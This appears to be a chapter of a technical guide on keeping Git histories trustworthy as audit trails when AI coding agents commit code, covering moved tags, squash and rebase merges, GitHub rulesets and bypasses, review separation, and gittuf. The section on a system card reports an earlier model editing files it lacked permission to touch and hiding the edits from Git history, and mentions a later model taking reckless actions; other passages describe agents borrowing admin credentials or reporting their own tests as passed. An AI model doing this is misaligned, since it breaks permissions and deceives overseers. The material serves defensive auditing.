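People rely on tags not to change even more than they do on branches. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared successive Software Heritage snapshots from February 2016 to October 2025 and found 10,171,046 tag alterations in 188,713 repositories, about 0.41% of those with at least two snapshots and a tag. It counted one alteration for each tag that disappeared or changed between two snapshots, so the total isn't comparable with the 12.5 billion in the earlier study.

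Deletions made up 93.85% of the total. Many were housekeeping. JetBrains deleted tens of thousands of tags from one repository because they slowed Git down, and that repository and 28 of its forks account for 742,919 deletions. A deleted tag is also easy to notice, because anyone who tries to fetch it gets an error.

The other 626,008 alterations were moves, in which the tag kept its name but pointed to something else. The files changed in 68.15% of these moves, so someone who downloaded the same version twice could have received different files without warning.

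In March 2025, an attacker used this against `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component that many projects run in GitHub's CI service to list the files a change has touched. Projects usually choose a version of such a component by its tag, such as `v39`. On 14 March, 346 tags in a copy of the component's repository moved to the same malicious commit, whose code wrote the CI machine's memory, including passwords and access tokens, into the job's log. Rapaport and colleagues had snapshots of that copy, which was in Zendesk's account, from before and after the attack.

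Of the 346 tags, 340 had stayed the same for at least 148 days. A team could have reviewed the component in the autumn, found it harmless, and run different code under the same tag in March. The team's own Git history would not have shown the switch, because nothing in its repository had changed. If the web shop's `agent.yml` had used the component at `v39`, the file and its commit hash would have been identical before and after the attack. Workflows should therefore name outside components by commit hash. Teams that run agents in CI have another reason to do this, because the agent's credentials may be in the memory of the same machine.

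Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, records the expected hash of each package's source code as well as its tag. The researchers found that its packages referred to 32 altered tags. When they rebuilt those packages without Nixpkgs' store of saved copies, seven failed, four because the tag was gone and three because the files no longer matched the hash. These failures are a nuisance, but much better than silently building altered code. Since August 2025, GitHub has offered releases whose tags nobody can move, but a project has to turn this on.

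### Edits that an AI model kept out of Git

In one documented case, an AI model tried to keep its own unauthorised edits out of the record. The case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners.

During internal testing, an earlier version of the model found a way to edit files it did not have permission to edit, then took further steps to keep the changes out of the Git change history. It may not have used a force-push, since an edit can be missing from a history that nobody has rewritten, so a check for force-pushes might not have caught it.

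Anthropic estimates that earlier versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden, and then tried to hide them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Its automated monitoring of past transcripts found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million from Claude Code. The company found no clear case in the final version. These rates depend on what the monitoring could detect, and it would be most likely to miss a successful cover-up. Anthropic also cautions that the rate could be higher in other kinds of use.

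Researchers at the company also examined the model's internal activity during the cover-ups. They found patterns that they associate with concealment and avoiding suspicion, and concluded that these versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where the written reasoning left this unclear. That conclusion depends on how well the researchers' labels fit the patterns, but the labels aren't needed to show that the model made the edits and then acted to keep them out of the history.

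Later models haven't clearly improved on the final version in this respect. Anthropic describes the alignment of Claude Opus 4.8, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, as similar to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the model Mythos 5, rates Mythos 5's alignment slightly below Mythos Preview's and reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. These judgements are about behaviour in general and don't establish how often a current model would hide an edit from Git.

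The evidence in the Mythos Preview case came from transcripts and the model's internal activity. A team without access to a model's internals can still use transcripts if it stores them where the agent can't change them. It can compare the files the transcript shows the agent editing with the files in the agent's commits, and ask about any that are missing from the commits. Most will be temporary files or abandoned attempts, but an edit to a file outside the task deserves a closer look.

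## What squash and rebase merges remove

An agent's commits can disappear from `main` without a force-push, because some merge options on a forge replace them with new ones. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three options. A merge commit keeps the original commits, a squash merge combines them into a single new commit, and a rebase merge copies them one by one. Teams mostly choose based on how they want the history to look, but the choice also affects how much of the agent's work an investigator can later find.

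### Six commits, merged in three ways

Suppose `main` contains only commit A, in which Maya created a `service.yaml` with three lines: `copies: 2`, `memory: 1GB` and `login_check: on`. She asks Copilot to prepare the shop for a sale. Copilot makes five commits on its own branch and opens a pull request. Maya then adds a sixth commit to the branch.

| Commit | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copilot | Raises `copies` to 20 |
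| 2 | Copilot | Adds a load test |
| 3 | Copilot | Sets `login_check` to `off` so that the load test can run |
| 4 | Copilot | Raises `memory` to 2GB |
| 5 | Copilot | Sets `login_check` back to `on` |
| 6 | Maya | Lowers `copies` to 16 |

GitHub signs Copilot's commits, which include a trailer naming Maya as co-author and a link to the session log. Maya signs her own commits with her own key. She then merges the pull request on GitHub, and nobody else has changed `main` in the meantime.

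| | Merge commit | Squash merge | Rebase merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commits on `main` | 7: the originals and a merge commit, M | 1: S | 6 copies: 1′ to 6′ |
| Author | Unchanged; Maya for M | Copilot, which opened the pull request | Unchanged |
| Committer | Unchanged; GitHub for M | GitHub | Maya |
| Co-authors | Maya, on Copilot's commits | Maya | Maya, on the copies of Copilot's commits |
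| Signatures | All six originals, plus GitHub's on M | GitHub's on S | None |
| Session-log trailers | 5 | Depends on the message settings | 5 |
| Login check switched off | Visible in commit 3 | Not visible in the files | Visible in 3′ |

All three methods leave the same files on `main`, but the hashes cover different things:

```
hash(M)  = H(tree of 6, hash(A) and hash(6), author, committer, message)
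hash(S)  = H(tree of 6, hash(A),             author, committer, message)
hash(6′) = H(tree of 6, hash(5′),            author, new committer, message)
```

Commit 6 is a parent of the merge commit M, so an auditor who saved M's hash can verify all six original commits. The squash commit S has only A as a parent. If someone later produces six commits and claims that S came from them, the auditor can check whether the last one has the same tree as S. A match confirms the final files, but not what happened in commits 1 to 5.

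GitLab's squash merge has the same effect. According to a copy of GitLab's documentation distributed by Debian, it is equivalent to running `git merge --squash` and then `git commit`. GitLab's *Squash and merge* misleadingly claims that the new commit "retains the full commit history". GitLab may also add a merge commit, but that commit leads back to the squashed commit, not to the originals.

### Who gets the credit for each line

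On GitHub, the author of a squashed commit is whoever opened the pull request. Until 2019 that was the only name on it, but GitHub now adds every other commit author as a co-author, according to its *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019). If Maya had opened the pull request for the same six commits, she would be listed as the author of S and Copilot as a co-author. Since 2022, GitHub has shown the author's name before the merge.

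The announcement promises credit to people who wrote a commit but doesn't mention people named only in a co-author trailer, which is where Copilot puts the person who gave it the task. If Maya hadn't added commit 6, her name would have been only in those trailers. A team that relies on these trailers should check the result of a trial merge.

Other tools record authorship differently. GitLab names the creator of the merge request as the author of the squash commit, but it once used the author of the last commit. In GitLab's *Squash should use the author of the merge request*, a user complains that a colleague who made small style corrections before merging became the author of everyone's work. Under the old rule, Maya would have become the author of S by changing one number. Mergify's *How to Change the Default Commit Message on GitHub* offers a template that lists co-authors but leaves out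 bots and the person who opened the pull request. If Maya had opened the pull request and Mergify treated Copilot as a bot, the list would be empty.

These choices matter most when someone uses `git blame`, the command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. People often start there when a setting causes trouble. In the example, it gives these answers:

| Line | Merge commit | Squash merge | Rebase merge |
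|---|---|---|---|
| `copies: 16` | Maya, commit 6 | Copilot, S | Maya, 6′ |
| `memory: 2GB` | Copilot, commit 4 | Copilot, S | Copilot, 4′ |
| `login_check: on` | Copilot, commit 5 | Maya, commit A | Copilot, 5′ |

After the squash, Git lists Copilot as the author of the number Maya chose. The last line is a more serious problem. It is the same in A and S, so `git blame` doesn't show that the agent ever changed the login check. With either of the other methods, an investigator would find the commit that switched the check back on and look for the one that switched it off. This could matter a great deal if a test server with real customer data was running the agent's branch while the check was off.

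Squashing removed part of the record in this example, although nobody tried to hide anything. Copilot corrected its own change, Maya reviewed the result and GitHub merged it as she asked. According to GitHub, a disadvantage of squashing is that people lose information about when specific changes were made and who made them. The order of the agent's steps is also lost, so the history of `main` doesn't show whether the load test came before or after the login check was turned off.

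### Session-log links and other trailers

Whether Copilot's session-log links reach `main` after a squash depends on a setting for the default commit message. GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message when merging a pull* (2022) describes the choices, which would give S one of these messages:

| Setting | Message of S | Session-log links |
|---|---|---|
| Default message | Pull request title and list of commits | Only if the list includes the full messages |
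| Pull request title | Title | No |
| Title and commit details | Title and list of commits | Only if the list includes the full messages |
| Title and description | Title and the pull request's description | Only if the description includes them |

If the pull request had contained only a single commit by Copilot, the default squash message would have been that commit's title and message, including the trailer. Two pull requests in the same repository can therefore leave different evidence because one needed a second commit to correct the first. Whoever merges can also edit the message, and a program that merges through GitHub's API can supply its own.

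Even when a link survives, software may not find it. Git recognises trailers only in the last paragraph of a message, so a link in the middle of a list of commits is ordinary text. The layout of the last paragraph matters as well. xuwang, in *fix(agentic): keep Closes and Changelog in separate paragraphs so trailers parse*, describes an automated integrator that put the line `Closes #N` directly above a `Changelog:` trailer when it wrote squash messages. The first line isn't a valid trailer, so Git stopped recognising the second one, and the change silently went missing from the changelog. The same mistake would hide a session-log link from an audit script. To see which trailers Git recognises in the latest commit, a team can run:

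```
git log --max-count=1 --format="%(trailers)" main
```

GitLab's default loses more, because a squashed commit's message contains only the merge request's title, according to GitLab's *Commit message templates*. Suppose Claude Code works in Maya's terminal, commits under her name and adds its usual `Co-Authored-By` trailer. If Maya opens the merge request and squashes it with the default template, `main` gets a commit that names her as author and doesn't mention an agent, even though every original commit had the trailer.

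Project maintainers can change the template. The variable `%{co_authored_by}` looks like the solution, but it lists the authors of the commits, and here the author is Maya. In GitLab's *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message*, a user asks for the existing trailers to be copied instead. Until GitLab offers that, `%{all_commits}` is the safer choice because it includes the messages of up to 100 commits. A template for the web shop might be:

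```
%{title}

%{all_commits}

Merge-Request: %{url}
```

The agent's labels would then survive as text, and a valid trailer would lead to the merge request.

Squash merges can also remove trailers unrelated to agents. One GitLab customer uses trailers to record a hash of the configuration for its automatic checks and any checks a developer skipped. In GitLab's *Support Full Suite of git trailers in template variables*, the customer reports that squashing on the website drops these trailers. The customer's workarounds were to edit each message by hand or squash on a developer's own computer.

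### Signatures after a merge

A squash merge throws away the six original signatures. S would normally still get a "Verified" badge, because GitHub signs commits made on its website. S names Copilot as its author, but the badge no longer shows that Copilot made the changes.

Squashing can also add a signature to work that never had one. GitLab's *Update and clarify signed commits behavior* recommends squash merging when outside contributors can't sign their commits, but the new signature isn't evidence of who wrote the original commits.

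GitLab signs squashed commits only if an administrator or project owner has turned on signing for commits made on the website. The committer of a squashed commit is normally the person who started the squash, but when GitLab signs the commit, it puts its own address in the committer field by default. The person who merged the agent's work is then recorded only in the merge request.

A rebase merge keeps the separate commits but not their signatures, because each copy has a new parent or a new committer. GitHub says it doesn't sign the copies with its own key because it modified these commits but didn't truly create them. It can't sign them for Maya because it doesn't have her private key. GitLab has the same problem when someone rebases a merge request on its website.

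Both companies suggest rebasing on one's own computer and pushing the result. This preserves an agent's signatures only if `main` hasn't changed since the branch began. Git then has nothing to rebase and leaves the original commits unchanged, although GitHub's rebase button makes new commits even in this case. If `main` has changed, Git creates copies of the commits on Maya's computer, without Copilot's signatures. If she has set Git to sign commits, it signs the copies with her key and they get their badges.

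According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, if a branch requires signed commits, only a pull request's author can squash and merge it into that branch on the website. Under that rule, Maya couldn't do this with a pull request that Copilot opened. In 2021, GitHub did not sign squash merges of other people's pull requests, which would explain the restriction. GitHub's current page on signatures no longer mentions that exception, so the restriction may be out of date, but it was still in the documentation for GitHub's newer rules in August 2026.

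If that restriction still applies, a team that also requires a linear history, which forbids merge commits, has no suitable merge option for an agent's pull request, because Maya can't use the squash option and the rebased copies are unsigned. She would have to squash on her own computer, where Git by default records her as both author and committer. Git's draft message for a local squash lists the original commits with their authors and hashes, so she should keep that text.

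### When the merge template was the evidence

Merge settings also affect attempts to recognise agents by their writing. The AUC of Horikawa and colleagues' detector for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61, then recovered. Detectors trained on more recent commits also did badly in those months, so old training data probably wasn't the cause.

The researchers found a more likely cause in the text of squash merge messages. Copilot's pull requests often contain a commit called "Initial plan", and a squash message that lists the commits includes that line. The share of Copilot commits on main branches with this line fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and then rose again. The share with a bulleted list of squashed commits fell and rose in the same way. These lists make a message longer and give it a recognisable format, and the detector used both length and format.

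The researchers call this "one possible explanation". The timing alone can't prove it, but another of their results makes it more plausible. When they left the "Initial plan" lines and co-author trailers in the text, their word-based Copilot detector's AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.907 on commits of similar size. Much of what looked like Copilot's style may have come from how people merged its work.

Merge methods also distort simple commit counts. The six commits in the web shop would count as five by Copilot and one by Maya after a rebase merge, but as one by Copilot after a squash merge.

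Horikawa and colleagues advise agent developers to record attribution in a form that survives squash merges, "such as signed commit metadata". The aim is right, but a signature on the agent's own commit doesn't survive a squash any better than a trailer does. The forge would have to copy the attribution into the new commit, or someone would have to keep the original commit.

### Is the pull request enough?

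There are good reasons to squash. The personal blog post *Squash and Merge* (tenthirtyam, 2026) argues that `main` should show the history of the project, not how someone debugged a feature over an afternoon. This argument is stronger for agents, which can produce dozens of small corrections in one task. A squashed change is also easy to undo, because Maya can revert S with one command and be sure she has undone every part of it.

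Merge commits offer most of the same benefits. `git log --first-parent main` lists M without the six commits it merged, and `git revert -m 1` undoes the whole merge. After that revert, though, merging the same branch again won't bring its changes back. For most teams, keeping the agent's signed commits seems worth this drawback.

Supporters of squashing can fairly reply that nothing is lost for a recent change on the same forge, because the pull request still shows the original commits, discussion and approvals. GitHub usually puts the pull request number in the squashed commit's title, so an investigator can go from `git blame` to S, then to the pull request, and then to commit 3 and its session log. GitHub also keeps the original commits' verification records.

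GitHub may no longer have the original commits when an audit takes place several years later, because its pages on merge methods don't specify a minimum period for keeping them. After a squash, the team usually deletes the agent's branch, which leaves the six commits unreachable from any branch. An ordinary clone then contains the squash commit S but none of the originals.

A company that moves to another forge by pushing such a clone therefore leaves behind the six commits and the pull request's discussion and approvals. A migration tool may copy some of this, and the company should test the tool on a squashed pull request before closing the old account. GitHub's verification records apply only within a repository and its forks, so the new forge would have to recheck any surviving signatures with whatever keys it has.

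Deleting the repository also deletes the pull request. Maya's clone would still have `main`. If she had used a merge commit, `main` would include all six commits, Copilot's signatures and the links to the session logs. If she had squashed, it would have only S in place of the six commits.

A participant in a discussion hosted by the Eclipse Foundation raised a similar problem with copyright. A project's legal notice referred readers to the repository logs for the names of the code's contributors, and the participant asked how anyone could tell who wrote the code after the commits had been squashed.

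A team that wants to keep squashing can tag the last original commit before deleting the branch. In the web shop, a tag on commit 6 keeps all six commits reachable, and every new clone will include them. The tag needs protection against being moved or deleted, and the squashed commit's message should include the hash of commit 6. An auditor who trusts S can then check that the tagged commits are the ones Maya merged.

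## Branch protection and its gaps

A tag that preserves an agent's original commits is useful only while nobody can move or delete it. Git can't enforce that, so teams rely on rules in the forge. On GitHub these are branch protection rules or the newer rulesets. GitHub's *About rulesets* defines a ruleset as a named list of rules that applies to chosen branches or tags. Each ruleset can have a bypass list of people and programs that may ignore its rules.

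Six rules affect how well `main` works as an audit trail:

| Rule on `main` | Effect | Test it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Block force-pushes | Each new tip has to descend from the old one | Integrity, retention |
| Restrict deletions | Nobody can delete the branch | Retention |
| Require a pull request | Each change leaves a proposal on the forge, opened by an authenticated account | Completeness, attribution |
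| Require reviews | Another account has to approve the change | Independence |
| Require signatures | GitHub rejects commits it can't verify | Attribution |
| Require a linear history | Nobody can add a merge commit | None |

According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, the first two rules are on by default in a new ruleset. A pull request doesn't need anyone's approval unless the team also requires reviews. The signature rule accepts "Partially verified" commits, so the author and the signer can still be different people. Requiring a linear history forces the team to use squash or rebase merges, which discard the agent's original commits or their signatures. Allowing only merge commits is better for an audit, and a ruleset can enforce this too.

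A clone contains none of these rules, because they are in the forge's database. Someone with only a copy of the web shop's repository can't tell whether `main` blocked force-pushes on the day commit B arrived. On GitHub, anyone who can read a repository can see its active rulesets, but these may have changed since the commit arrived. GitHub keeps a ruleset's earlier versions for 180 days (GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository*). A team can export a ruleset to a file, but the file leaves out the bypass list (GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization*). A team that may have to explain an old merge should regularly save both the ruleset and its bypass list.

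### Exemptions for people and programs

The older branch protection rules exempt administrators by default, unless "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" is turned on. Rulesets block administrators too unless someone adds them to the bypass list, according to *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Both kinds can cover the same branch, so a team should check which kind each of its protections is.

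If a bypass list includes everyone with the write role, it also covers the agent's machine user, which needs write access to push its own branch. Administrators have had less reason to add a whole role since May 2026, when GitHub began letting them add individual users and service accounts (GitHub, 2026).

The type of bypass also affects what record is left. "Always allow" lets an account push directly to the branch. "For pull requests only" requires it to open a pull request first, which leaves a record there and in the audit log. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) announced a third type, "Exempt", which lets an account skip the rules silently and is meant for trusted, high-volume automation. Exempting an AI agent would remove the signals that an investigator needs most, even though the agent may seem to fit that description.

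Bypass lists grow partly because software suppliers ask to be added to them. Mintlify, which hosts documentation websites, tells customers to add its app to the bypass list of every ruleset on the branch they publish from, so that it can merge without reviews or checks. That may be reasonable for a repository that contains only documentation, but in the web shop's repository it would let an outside company's program change production.

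Some entries also stay in place after the reason for them is gone. Teams that exempted Copilot in late 2025 did so because it couldn't sign commits. It has been able to since April 2026, but the old entry may still excuse it from every other rule in the same ruleset. GitHub warns that Copilot may still be unable to follow some rules about commit metadata, such as message format. A team with that problem can put those rules in a separate ruleset and exempt Copilot only there.

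### Branches and tags that no rule covers

If the GitOps controller deploys from the `env/prod` branch and the team has protected only `main`, an agent with write access can change production without a pull request. A ruleset pattern can also miss a deployment branch. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, an asterisk doesn't match a slash, so `env/*` covers `env/prod` but misses `env/prod/eu`. The pattern `env/**/*` covers both.

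Tags need their own ruleset restricting updates and deletions, because a rule on `main` does not stop someone from moving tags, as happened in the tj-actions attack. A ruleset also blocks nothing if it is set to "Disabled" or to "Evaluate", a trial mode that only reports what it would have blocked. Auditors can check for these gaps by listing every branch and tag that a controller, build or release reads and confirming that an active ruleset covers each one.

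### Approvals that outlast the change

Suppose Omar, another engineer, approves the agent's change to 20 copies, and the agent then pushes a second commit that sets the number to 200. By default, Omar's approval still counts, so the record shows him approving a pull request whose final number he never saw.

With the setting "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed" turned on, GitHub saves the set of changes at the moment of approval and cancels the approval if that set changes. Another setting requires that the latest version be approved by someone other than the last person who pushed. It leaves older approvals in place, so if the team requires two, one of them may still be for an earlier version. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals to teams worried about people adding unreviewed content.

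The second setting is still useful alongside the first. If the agent opened the pull request and Maya pushed the last commit, she isn't the pull request's author, so without this setting she could approve her own commit.

### Approvals and test results from programs

Each job on GitHub Actions gets an automatic access token, and an organisation can allow these tokens to approve pull requests. When GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to control this, it allowed such approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. GitHub now leaves the permission off in new organisations, so older ones have more reason to check it. Making the tokens read-only by default is not a substitute for turning this permission off, because anyone with write access can give a job more permissions by editing its workflow file.

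Administrators can let an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, count towards the number of approvals a pull request needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and a repository's administrators can limit it to certain file paths. GitHub's page *Approving a pull request with required reviews* still says that Copilot's reviews don't count, which is no longer true where administrators have turned the feature on.

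A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The announcement of AI approvals mentions no exception for those pull requests, so if a team turns approvals on, Copilot may be able to give the only required approval for a change it wrote. A separate AI review can catch mistakes, but the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the change, and neither can be held accountable for the result. Limiting these approvals to files such as `README.md` seems sensible, and they should not cover `service.yaml`.

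Required tests have a similar weakness, because any person or program with write access can report a test as passed unless the team specifies which app GitHub should accept the result from. Without that restriction, an agent with write access might be able to report that its own commits passed an automated test for gitsign signatures or disclosure trailers.

### Rules that someone can change

Yelgundhalli and colleagues describe how one privileged user can briefly disable a rule, make a change it would have blocked, and then restore it. No single rule prevents this. GitHub's ruleset history now shows both rule edits for 180 days, so the paper's claim that this evades detection is too strong for GitHub if someone checks the history. The "Rule Insights" page lists actions that passed, failed or bypassed a ruleset, but it may not list a push made while the ruleset was off. An auditor should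 therefore compare the times of rule changes with the times of pushes.

Some release pipelines turn a protection off so that a bot can push, then turn it back on. This fills the history of protection settings with harmless edits, which make a harmful one hard to spot. Giving the bot a narrow bypass entry is better.

SLSA, a framework of security levels for producing software, treats continuous enforcement of controls as a separate requirement. It is the focus of Level 3 for source code in version 1.2, so a screenshot of today's settings would be poor evidence that the controls were in force when a change was merged last month.

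The agent should be unable to edit the rules. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules*, a token needs write access to "Administration" to create a ruleset, and an agent that edits configuration files doesn't need that permission. If the agent borrows the credentials of an administrator such as Maya, it may have the permission even though nobody decided to grant it. Creating the rulesets at the organisation level also helps, because a repository's administrators can't edit them there. An organisation owner can still edit them alone, which is one of the problems gittuf tries to solve.

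### Can the person who set the task approve the result?

Separation of duties means that no one person can both make a change and approve it. GitHub enforces this by comparing accounts, which becomes less reliable when an agent writes the change:

| How the agent opens the pull request | Does Maya's approval count? |
|---|---|
| With Maya's account | No, because GitHub treats her as the author |
| As Copilot, at Maya's request | No |
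| As Copilot, in an automation Maya created | No |
| With the team's own bot account | Yes, if she has write access |

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that when someone requests work from Copilot, their own approval won't count and another reviewer must approve it. GitHub applies the same restriction to automations, which run on a schedule or in response to events, by attributing their work to whoever created them.

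GitHub can do this because it can identify who gave Copilot the task. It generally can't identify who gave `shop-agent[bot]` a task, and its documentation describes no equivalent rule for other companies' agents. Giving the agent its own account therefore improves attribution but can weaken review. Omar had to approve the agent's work while it used Maya's account, but once it has a bot account, Maya can request a change and approve it herself.

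There is a case for letting Maya approve the change, because she didn't write it, may notice the agent's mistakes as well as Omar would, and knows what she asked for. But required reviews are also meant to stop one person, or an intruder using that person's account, from changing production alone. Her approval doesn't prevent that, because she could have told the agent exactly what to write. GitHub's stricter rule is better for a repository that controls production, and a team with its own bot can get much the same effect by requiring two approvals from people.

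Even under the Copilot rule, only one person may have read the change. When Maya writes code herself and Omar approves it, both know what it contains, but when Copilot writes it for her, she may have read only her own request. SLSA's *Source* requires "two trusted persons" to review every change to a protected branch at Level 4, its highest level. If an agent doesn't count as a trusted person, Omar's approval doesn't meet this requirement unless Maya has also reviewed the change.

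GitHub doesn't let the person who asked Copilot to create a pull request approve it, but its documentation isn't clear about whether this rule also covers a colleague who later directs changes in a comment. And if an agent runs on a developer's laptop with access to both the developer's account and a bot account, it may be able to open a pull request with one and approve it with the other.

### What Copilot may push to

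GitHub's built-in limits on the Copilot cloud agent are stricter than most teams would set up themselves. Only people with write access can give it a task. Its changes can go to only one branch, normally a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`, and it can't run `git push` itself. It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. The repository's branch rules apply to it as they do to people.

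Copilot usually works on a new branch, but mentioning `@copilot` on an existing pull request gives it write access to that pull request's branch. Suppose the web shop promotes changes by opening a pull request from `staging` to `main`, and a controller deploys `staging` to a test system. Mentioning `@copilot` on that pull request could let Copilot change the test system directly, unless `staging` has its own rules.

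GitHub also waits to run automated workflows on Copilot's changes until someone with write access approves the run, because workflows may have access to secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove that step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Teams that do so get test results sooner, but they should first check which secrets their workflows can read.

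### A configuration for the web shop

Suppose the team wants its own agent to propose changes to the shop's configuration, but not to merge them, rewrite history or alter the rules. The agent gets a GitHub App that the team installs only on this repository, with permission to write files and pull requests and no "Administration" permission. The organisation then defines four rulesets, summarised here in plain words:

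```
1. History of main                    bypass: nobody
   block force-pushes, restrict deletions
   require signed commits
   require a pull request; allow merge commits only

2. Review of main                     bypass: on-call team,
                                      for pull requests only
   two approvals from the team "engineers"
   dismiss stale approvals
   last push needs approval from someone else
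   code-owner approval for sensitive files
   required tests, accepted only from the team's test app

3. All branches except agent/**/*     exempt: team "engineers"
   restrict creations, updates and deletions

4. All tags                           bypass: nobody
   restrict updates and deletions
```

The team "engineers" contains only people. An ordinary review rule accepts an approval from any account with write access, which could include another agent, but this rule counts only approvals from members of "engineers". Code owners are the people or teams responsible for certain paths, as listed in the repository's `CODEOWNERS` file. Here they should cover the workflow files, the agent's standing instructions and `CODEOWNERS` itself.

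The third ruleset prevents the agent from merging. Without it, an app that can write files could merge its own pull request once it was approved. The ruleset also confines the agent to branches that begin with `agent/`, much as GitHub confines Copilot. A team that also uses Copilot should add `copilot/**/*` to the exceptions. The silent "Exempt" type suits the engineers here because it exempts them from this ruleset only. Their ordinary merges then don't appear as bypasses, so a real bypass is easier to find.

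To get commit B into production, the agent would now push it to `agent/sale` and open a pull request. Maya and Omar approve it. The agent then notices an error and pushes a correction, so GitHub cancels both approvals. Maya and Omar read the new version and approve again, and Omar merges it with a merge commit, which keeps the agent's signed commits on `main`.

Before relying on this, the team should use the agent's credentials in a test copy of the repository to confirm that GitHub refuses each of these actions:

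| Action by the agent | What should block it |
|---|---|
| Merge an approved pull request | Ruleset 3 |
| Push directly to `main` | Rulesets 1 and 3 |
| Force-push or delete `main` | Rulesets 1 and 3 |
| Move or delete a release tag | Ruleset 4 |
| Report a required test as passed | The named test app in ruleset 2 |
| Edit a ruleset | The missing "Administration" permission |

Ruleset 1 would reject commits signed with gitsign, so the agent should ask GitHub to create and sign its commits.

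### What the rules cost

The main drawback of requiring two approvals is the time reviewers spend. GitHub sets the number of approvals by branch and file path, so Maya's own changes need two as well. She can't approve her own changes or those Copilot makes at her request, so the team needs at least three engineers. A smaller team could require one approval and accept that Maya may be the only person who reads what her bot wrote.

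Dismissing stale approvals adds to reviewers' work, because an approval can lapse when someone merges a related change into `main`, even if the agent has pushed nothing. If an agent opens twenty pull requests a day, reviewers may start approving them without reading, and GitHub records careless and careful approvals the same way. Giving the agent fewer, larger tasks, or applying a lighter rule to files that can't affect production, would probably help more than adding a third reviewer.

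Rulesets on private repositories require a paid plan, and organisation-wide rulesets require GitHub Team or Enterprise. Blocking force-pushes can also prevent administrators from renaming the default branch, though this is a smaller problem.

### Emergencies

If an online shop goes down at three in the morning, waiting for two reviewers could do more harm than a bad change. That is a good reason to let the engineer on call skip review, but not to let them skip every branch protection rule. They can quickly restore a working configuration with a new commit. Force-pushing `main` is unnecessary and would destroy evidence of what caused the failure.

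The configuration therefore keeps history and review in separate rulesets. This separation works because, according to Mintlify's instructions, its app can't merge if even one applicable ruleset lacks the bypass entry. An engineer on call can open a pull request that reverts commit B, bypass ruleset 2 and merge it within minutes. Ruleset 1 still applies, so B, the revert and the engineer's account all remain on record. Omar can review the change in the morning, using the list of bypasses on the "Rule Insights" page.

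The agent should not be on the list of accounts that can bypass branch protection in an emergency, even if it is the first to detect the failure. It can prepare the revert and page the on-call engineer. The engineer's credentials also have to stay off any machine where the agent runs, or the agent could use them to bypass the protection.

A few emergencies require rewriting history, such as when someone commits customer records by mistake. An organisation owner must then disable rulesets 1 and 2, with a second person watching, because either one would block a direct force-push to `main`. One of the engineers, who are exempt from ruleset 3, can then push the cleaned history, and the owner restores both rulesets as soon as the old commits are off the branch. The team should save the times of these rule changes with its record of the old and new hashes, because GitHub keeps its ruleset history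 for only 180 days.

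## Signed logs of branch changes and other independent records

Branch rules control who may move `main`, but they leave no record in the repository of where it pointed last week. Signatures don't provide one either, because Git can sign a commit, or the object that describes a release tag, but not the ref that points to either. A server can therefore give Maya an old commit as the latest state of `main`, and `git verify-commit` will accept it because the signature is genuine.

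In 2016, Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, in *On omitting commits and committing omissions*, showed how much damage an attacker can do by changing refs alone. They confirmed that their attacks worked on a standard Git server, GitHub and GitLab. In the web shop, the attacks would look like this:

| Attack | Change to the ref | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | `main` points to an earlier commit on the same branch | A security fix disappears |
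| Teleport | `main` points to a commit from another branch | The agent's untested work appears on `main` |
| Deletion | The tag `v1.0` is gone | A release disappears |

Every commit involved is real and correctly signed. Release tags have the same weakness. If the ref `v1.1` points to the signed tag object for release 1.0, `git tag --verify` still succeeds, so a script should also check that the name inside the tag object matches the requested tag name.

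Writing the branch's name into each commit wouldn't stop a rollback, because the older commit would also contain the right name. Since version 2.2.0, Git has offered push certificates, which are signed statements of what someone pushed. But people rarely use them, and a malicious server can withhold them or replay old ones. Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a shared log in which everyone who pushes adds a signed entry recording where the ref now points. Two of the researchers, Curtmola and Cappos, later helped develop gittuf, which builds on this idea.

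### How gittuf works

gittuf keeps its data in the repository, under three refs of its own: one for the log, one for the policy and one for approvals. gittuf's design document lists the fields of a log entry. In the notation used for signatures:

```
entry n = Sign(pusher's key, hash(entry n−1) + n + ref + new commit hash)
```

Each log entry is a signed Git commit that contains no files. Its parent is the previous entry, so Git protects old entries in the same way as old commits.

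The policy lists the keys that may change each branch, tag or file, and how many of their holders must agree. If the web shop had a third engineer, Priya, its policy might be, in plain words:

```
the policy itself:    2 of {Maya, Omar, Priya}, using separate owner keys
main:                 2 of {Maya, Omar, Priya}
agent/* branches:     1 of {agent}
```

An agent running on Maya's laptop may be able to use her everyday signing key, but it can't take part in changing the policy if she keeps her separate owner key elsewhere.

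In gittuf, any key can change a branch or file that no rule covers, so a team that wants to confine the agent to `service.yaml` needs rules for all the other files. This takes some work, but Guix's list of keys and Chainguard's policy file can't confine the agent to one file.

When a rule requires two people, one of them signs an approval attestation, a signed statement that identifies the change:

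```
approval = Sign(Maya's key, ref + current commit hash + hash of resulting tree)
```

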